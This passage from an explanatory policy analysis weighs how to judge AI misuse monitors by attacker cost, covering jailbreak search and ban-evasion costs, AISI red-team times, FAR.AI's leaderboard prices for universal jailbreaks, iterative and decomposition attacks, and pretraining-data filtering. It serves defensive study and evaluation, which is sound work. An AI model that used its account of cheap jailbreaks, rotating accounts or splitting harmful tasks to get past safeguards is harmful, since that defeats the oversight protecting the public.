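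The alternative is to judge a monitor by attacker cost, which is the money, time, skill, delay and risk of exposure that a misuser must accept to succeed. Testing laboratories similarly rate safes by how many minutes they resist a skilled burglar with particular tools.

The choice between these standards had practical consequences in June 2026. According to F5 (2026), a security company, the US controls that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 concerned a narrow jailbreak, one that works only on particular requests. Anthropic objected that every deployed model has such weaknesses and that one should not force the recall of a model serving hundreds of millions of people. The government lifted the controls after 18 days. Anthropic added a classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of tests but also flagged some legitimate work. Under a cost standard, the decision would have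 depended on how hard the jailbreak was to find and how much harm it made possible, rather than on its existence alone.

### What a misuser has to pay

| Cost | What it includes | Who pays it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Expert time, model fees and failed attempts | Whoever finds the method |
| Use | Model fees, extra requests and mistakes in the answers | Everyone, at each use |
| Exposure | Bans, investigation and possibly arrest | Everyone, at each use |
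| Delay | Waiting for a working method, or for a new one after a patch | Anyone in a hurry |
| Skill | Finding a method, and judging whether an answer is right | Mostly novices |

Search is the only one of these costs that a misuser can avoid entirely by copying someone else's jailbreak, which is why universal jailbreaks matter so much. A narrow jailbreak might be cheap to find, but the attacker needs another for the next kind of request. If a project needed 20 narrow jailbreaks at $300 each, the search would cost $6,000, and a universal jailbreak at $5,000 would be cheaper. An expert who lacked a single fact would need only one narrow jailbreak, at $300.

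Jailbreaking used to hinder attackers substantially by making the model's answers less accurate. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with Adam Gleave of the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, mentions a study in which jailbreaking reduced a model's accuracy by up to 92%. More recent work at Anthropic found almost no loss of accuracy in newer models. Gleave concludes that developers should not rely on this loss for safety.

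### A model of the total cost

The money costs fit into a simple formula:

cost = *F*/*k* + *n*(*c* + *dR*).

Here *F* is the cost of finding a method and *k* is the number of attackers who share it. Each attacker uses the method *n* times at a price of *c* per use. Each use has a chance *d* of leading to a ban, and a new account costs *R*.

Suppose the search costs $5,000 and each attacker uses the method 200 times. Each use costs $0.10 and carries a 5% chance of a ban, after which a new account costs $50. Each attacker then spends an average of $520 on using the method, $20 for the uses and $500 for replacing accounts. An attacker working alone pays $5,520, including the search. If 100 attackers share the method and split the search cost, each pays $570. The next table shows what happens when the provider improves one part of its defences.

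| | Lone attacker | Each of 100 who share |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | $5,520 | $570 |
| Search cost doubles | $10,520 | $620 |
| Chance of a ban doubles | $6,020 | $1,070 |

Making methods harder to find does most to stop the first attacker, but it adds only $50 to the bill of each person who shares the result. Once methods spread, the provider gains much more by detecting each use. Red-team exercises that look for universal jailbreaks mostly measure *F*, so they provide little evidence of how well a provider handles a method already in circulation.

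Some misusers share jailbreaking techniques. The notes to Gleave's interview cite Cambridge researchers who found that the armed group Boko Haram trained members of different cells to jailbreak language models. Gleave expects jailbreaks of the best-defended models to become valuable, like zero-day exploits, which use software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about.

Sharing a method widely gives the provider more chances to notice and patch it. If the provider patches every method after 1,000 uses, the 100 attackers need 20 methods to cover their 20,000 uses. Those methods cost $100,000 in total, which raises each attacker's cost from $570 to $1,520. A lone attacker who needs only 200 uses finishes before the first patch.

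The provider can also raise *R*. Gleave suggests requiring a minimum deposit for each account, which makes new accounts more expensive without requiring users to identify themselves. If a banned user forfeited a $100 deposit, the cost per attacker in the shared case would rise from $570 to $1,570. But a deposit would burden honest users who have little money, and it would not affect an attacker who uses stolen accounts.

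Arrest could matter far more than either. If one ban in 100 led to an arrest, and the attacker counted that as a $100,000 loss, the average cost of a ban would rise by $1,000. The attackers in the example receive about 10 bans each, so each would face an extra $10,000 in expected losses. Few documented cases suggest that misusers face a risk this high, especially when they work from another country under someone else's identity.

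### Hours of expert work

AISI measures the effort an attack requires mainly by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In tests using requests for help with biological misuse, they needed about 10 minutes for one leading model and over 7 hours for another released six months later, roughly 40 times as long.

Some of this rise came from having to find a method instead of copying one. On the older model, the tester exploited a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes is close to the time needed to use a shared method. On the newer model, the tester had to develop a new jailbreak, and most of the 7 hours went to finding it. If the new jailbreak became public before the developer fixed it, the next attacker might need only minutes.

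Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gives two further comparisons. Xander Davies leads AISI's red team.

| What AISI compared | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, on biology | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Other harmful requests and biology, on the same model | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Recent models from different providers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

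The second row shows that a model can be well defended against biological misuse and almost undefended against other harms. A single time or price for the whole model would hide this difference.

Davies attributes the improvement more to companies' investment in safeguards than to smarter models. In a public competition that AISI helped run, models' scores on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack. A company that releases a more capable model without improving its monitor can't assume that attacks will take more effort.

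At a hypothetical rate of $300 an hour for expert work, the 7-hour search would cost $2,100, which an organised criminal group could easily afford. The shortage of people able to do the work is probably a better barrier than the price. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts did.

Davies calls time a rough metric. The experts bring knowledge from systems they have already broken, so the same defence may take them less time to break a year later. AISI also cautions that its measure records only whether the model complied, not whether the answer was correct or a novice could use it.

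### Dollars per universal jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tried to estimate the cost of the search. In July 2026, the FAR.AI team tested 1,500 attacks built from 67 known techniques. A program combined the techniques at random for 1,000 of the attacks, and an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for the other 500. The test requests covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

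An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one of these fields. In Anthropic's red-teaming of its Constitutional Classifiers, a full universal jailbreak had to get answers to every question, so the two sets of counts are not comparable.

| Model | Found by random search | Found by expert selection | Average cost in random search |
|---|---|---|---|
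| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The average cost is the amount the team spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Multiplying the average by that number gives total spending of about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's selections worked much more often than the random ones, so an experienced attacker would probably pay less in model fees.

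Timm and colleagues also estimate what an attacker would pay to find just one reliable jailbreak. They assume that he tries each candidate briefly and tests only the promising ones at length. In simplified form, the estimate is

price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy factor.

If an attempt costs $0.05, each candidate takes 15 attempts on average, and one candidate in 100 works, the attacker can expect to spend about $75. The redundancy factor raises the estimate when the working attacks are near-copies of one another. A factor of 2 would make it $150.

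The correction for redundancy is debatable. If an attacker draws at random from FAR.AI's own collection, the expected number of draws to find one that works depends on how many of the attacks work, even if those attacks are similar. The correction makes more sense for an attacker with a different collection, which might not include the one idea that works.

Excluding biology, this second method gives a cost of $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the field. An attacker who tested every candidate at length would pay $719 to $954 for Grok 4.5 and about $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cost therefore depends heavily on how efficiently the attacker works, but the models' ranking did not change when the team varied its assumptions.

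FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a price of $24 for Grok 4.5 in cyber, where the second method gives $206. The technical results also do not support the announcement's claim that $58 bought an attack that worked in every field tested. The $58 is an average over attacks that worked in one or more fields, and the team found no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for biology.

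Random search found none for biology on any of the four models. Gleave explains that developers started with biology and that safeguards take about a year of work to mature. So, at least against these attacks, both weaker models were well defended in the field where misuse could kill the most people.

Where the search found no universal jailbreak, FAR.AI gives a lower limit of about $14,200 on the attacker's expected cost of finding one. If none of *N* candidates works, the 3/*n* rule for unbroken monitors implies that an attacker should expect to try at least *N*/3 candidates, and the limit is what trying that many would cost. It applies only to attacks of the same kind as those tried. It is also the same for every model and field without a universal jailbreak, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is better defended than GPT-5.6 Sol.

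### What the dollar figures leave out

FAR.AI excluded attacks that adapt to the model's refusals. It considers them powerful but more expensive to run. Such attacks could matter most for the models that seemed strongest. Cisco's *proprietary problems* compares single-message attacks with iterative ones on 15 commercial models. Iteration raised the success rate from 2.19% to 11.16% on Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% on GPT-5.4, but lowered it on three Amazon models. Gleave estimates that a determined expert could break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in weeks, which is far longer than AISI's 7 hours but well within reach of a funded group.

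The tests also cover only direct chats with a model, not agents that carry out tasks with tools. More importantly for decomposition, the team deliberately chose requests that are harmful in themselves and hard to present as innocent. An attacker whose sub-requests all look harmless may not need a jailbreak. He mainly needs the skill to divide the task and combine the answers, which neither FAR.AI's prices nor AISI's times measure.

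The dollar figures count only model fees. They assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and they leave out his labour and the cost of replacing banned accounts. If the search in the earlier example cost $58 instead of $5,000, a lone attacker would still pay $578, $500 of it for new accounts. Grok 4.5's price therefore covers only the search. A provider whose models are cheap to jailbreak could still make repeated misuse expensive if its detection were very good.

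Scoring errors matter less. When the team checked the automated graders against human labels, the graders had counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes, so the true number of universal jailbreaks may be higher than reported.

FAR.AI turned the tests into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found version of the listed attacks reliably obtains usable help with these threats. Other developers already use the defences needed to pass. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. A standard based on known attacks is a useful minimum because it would remove the attacks that take the least effort. FAR.AI acknowledges that meeting the standard does not certify that a model is secure.

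### Counting effort per success

A defence can raise attacker cost by making each attempt take longer or by making more attempts fail. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, combine both effects by defining the cost of a successful jailbreak as

average effort per harmful task ÷ share of tasks on which the attack succeeds.

If an attacker averages 5 messages per task and succeeds on half the tasks, each success takes 10 messages on average. If a defence raises the average to 8 messages per task and reduces the success rate to 10%, each success takes 80.

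Miah and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, to look for signs of manipulation across a conversation before answering. This defence multiplied the attacker's cost per success by 3.1 to 122, depending on the attack. The largest figure is based on only about 2 successes in 120 tasks, and a third would have reduced it to roughly 80.

Any figure for attacker cost should be reported with a false-positive rate, as the comparison with an earlier defence called STAIR shows. STAIR also raised the cost of most attacks, but it cut the share of harmless, sensitive-sounding requests answered in full from 93% to 53%. The defence by Miah and colleagues kept that share at 93%.

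### Attackers who can pay, copy or automate

A cost standard offers little protection against a state. A government that wanted help with a weapons programme could hire experts for months, and $14,200 would not affect its decision. It could also give each person a different account and accept some bans. It might care more about exposure than money, since a ban can reveal a secret project.

Automation makes searching for jailbreaks cheaper for everyone. AISI announced in February 2026 that it had an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that AISI testers also sent thousands of automated prompts to an unnamed system until it gave instructions for making a lethal mixture at home. If automation cut the search cost in the earlier example from $5,000 to $500, the lone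 attacker's total would fall from $5,520 to $1,020.

Defenders can partly counter automated attacks. Automation doesn't reduce the chance of a ban at each use, and sending thousands of prompts to search for a working attack gives the provider evidence. The provider can also automate its own testing and fix weaknesses before attackers find them. Even so, a single measurement of how difficult an attack is will go out of date. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress, and he expects this to continue.

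Displacement also limits what a provider can achieve by raising a misuser's costs. If an unguarded model would do the same job for $300 more in time and fees, the misuser will switch once the monitor adds more than $300.

### When one success is too many

For common crimes, deterring most attackers removes most of the harm. If a monitor reduces the number of people who use a model for fraud from 1,000 to 10, and the remaining 10 are no more successful than the others were, fraud falls by 99%.

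Now suppose that those 1,000 people want to start a pandemic and that each has an independent 5% chance of success. Without the monitor, at least one success is almost certain. With only 10 attackers left, the chance of at least one success is still about 40%, since

1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.40.

The attackers who remain are also likely to be the ones with the most money and skill, so their chances may be better than 5%. These numbers far overstate the real risk, but they illustrate why reducing the number of attackers by 99% reduces the risk of catastrophe by less than 99%.

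One argument for monitoring is that lowering the chance of a catastrophe is very valuable, even if the chance doesn't reach zero. The monitor is also only one barrier, since an attacker who gets past it still needs materials, equipment and practical ability. AISI adds that strong safeguards on the most capable models create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society can prepare before dangerous help becomes cheap and widely available. This argument is stronger for cyberattacks, where defenders can repair software, than for biology. Gleave points out that nobody can rewrite the human genome to resist viruses.

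It may also be too early to give up on prevention. Gleave argued for much of a decade that attackers would keep the advantage, but he now thinks defenders have it when a misuser wants detailed help over many messages. To succeed, the misuser needs the model to understand the harmful request and keep working on it for thousands of words without any monitor detecting it. He is much less optimistic about dual-use requests, which may contain nothing for a monitor to detect.

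### Withholding the capability instead

A rival view is that the public should have no access to the most dangerous capabilities, even with monitoring. A developer can restrict a model to vetted users, block a whole subject, or try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material.

Developers can do the last of these by filtering a model's pretraining data. A jailbreak can't extract knowledge that the model never acquired. The protection can also survive when someone downloads the model and removes its other safeguards, so filtering is especially attractive for open-weight models. OpenAI used it for gpt-oss, according to The Cognitive Revolution. AISI describes early evidence that filtering can remove harmful capabilities while preserving useful ones, but says it is unclear how precise and effective the method is in practice.

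Gleave thinks developers have been slow to adopt filtering because they don't want to interfere with the most expensive stage of training. FAR.AI can train a close copy of one small model for about $100,000 and a larger one for about $2 million, so researchers can test filtering without a leading company's budget.

Withholding capabilities also makes a system less useful to honest users. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake ferments, the system classified this as a biology question and passed it to a weaker model. The losses could be much larger in computer security. Malware that hides deep in an operating system resembles ordinary driver software, so a model with no knowledge useful for attacks would probably be poor at programming.

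The choice between monitoring and withholding can be stated as a comparison. Let *q* be the chance each year that someone gets past the monitor and causes a catastrophe with the model's help, *H* the harm, and *B* the yearly benefit that honest users would lose if the developer withheld the capability. Withholding is better when

*qH* > *B*.

A 0.1% annual chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $1 billion a year. A narrow set of instructions for making viruses more dangerous is unlikely to bring honest users that much benefit. General programming ability almost certainly brings them far more, so a provider has to rely on monitoring there and accept that some misuse will succeed.

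Nobody has a reliable estimate of *q*, which weakens the comparison where it matters most. Still, harm and benefit differ so much between fields that a developer can reasonably withhold a few biological capabilities and monitor the rest.

### Which misusers a given cost would stop

A misuser who acts for profit will stop when the cost exceeds what he expects to gain. In the original example, the attackers who share a method pay $2.85 per use. A fraudster who earns $2 from each use would lose money and stop, while one who earns $10 would continue. If each had to find his own method, the cost would be $27.60 per use and both would stop.

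Other misusers respond to different costs. The following table is a rough judgement based on what each group usually has.

| Misuser | What could stop them | What probably would not |
|---|---|---|
| Curious or impulsive person | A few refusals, or an hour of extra work | |
| Small-scale fraudster | Bans that cost more than each use earns | A high search cost, if a shared method is available |
| Organised criminal group | Fast patching, linked bans and a real risk of arrest | A few thousand dollars for a new method |
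| Would-be mass killer without expertise | The skill needed, and delay that allows police to intervene | Money alone |
| State | Exposure of a secret project, or having no access to the capability | Any cost measured so far |

AISI's 7 hours would therefore discourage many casual misusers, but FAR.AI's $58 would discourage hardly anyone who already had the necessary tools. The $14,200 limit might stop a small-scale fraudster from searching for his own method, but not from using a published one.

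These are predictions about deterrence, and neither organisation measured deterrence. To test them, a provider could introduce a deposit for new accounts in some countries before others and compare how many banned users return in each group. It would also have to check whether misuse rose on other companies' models.
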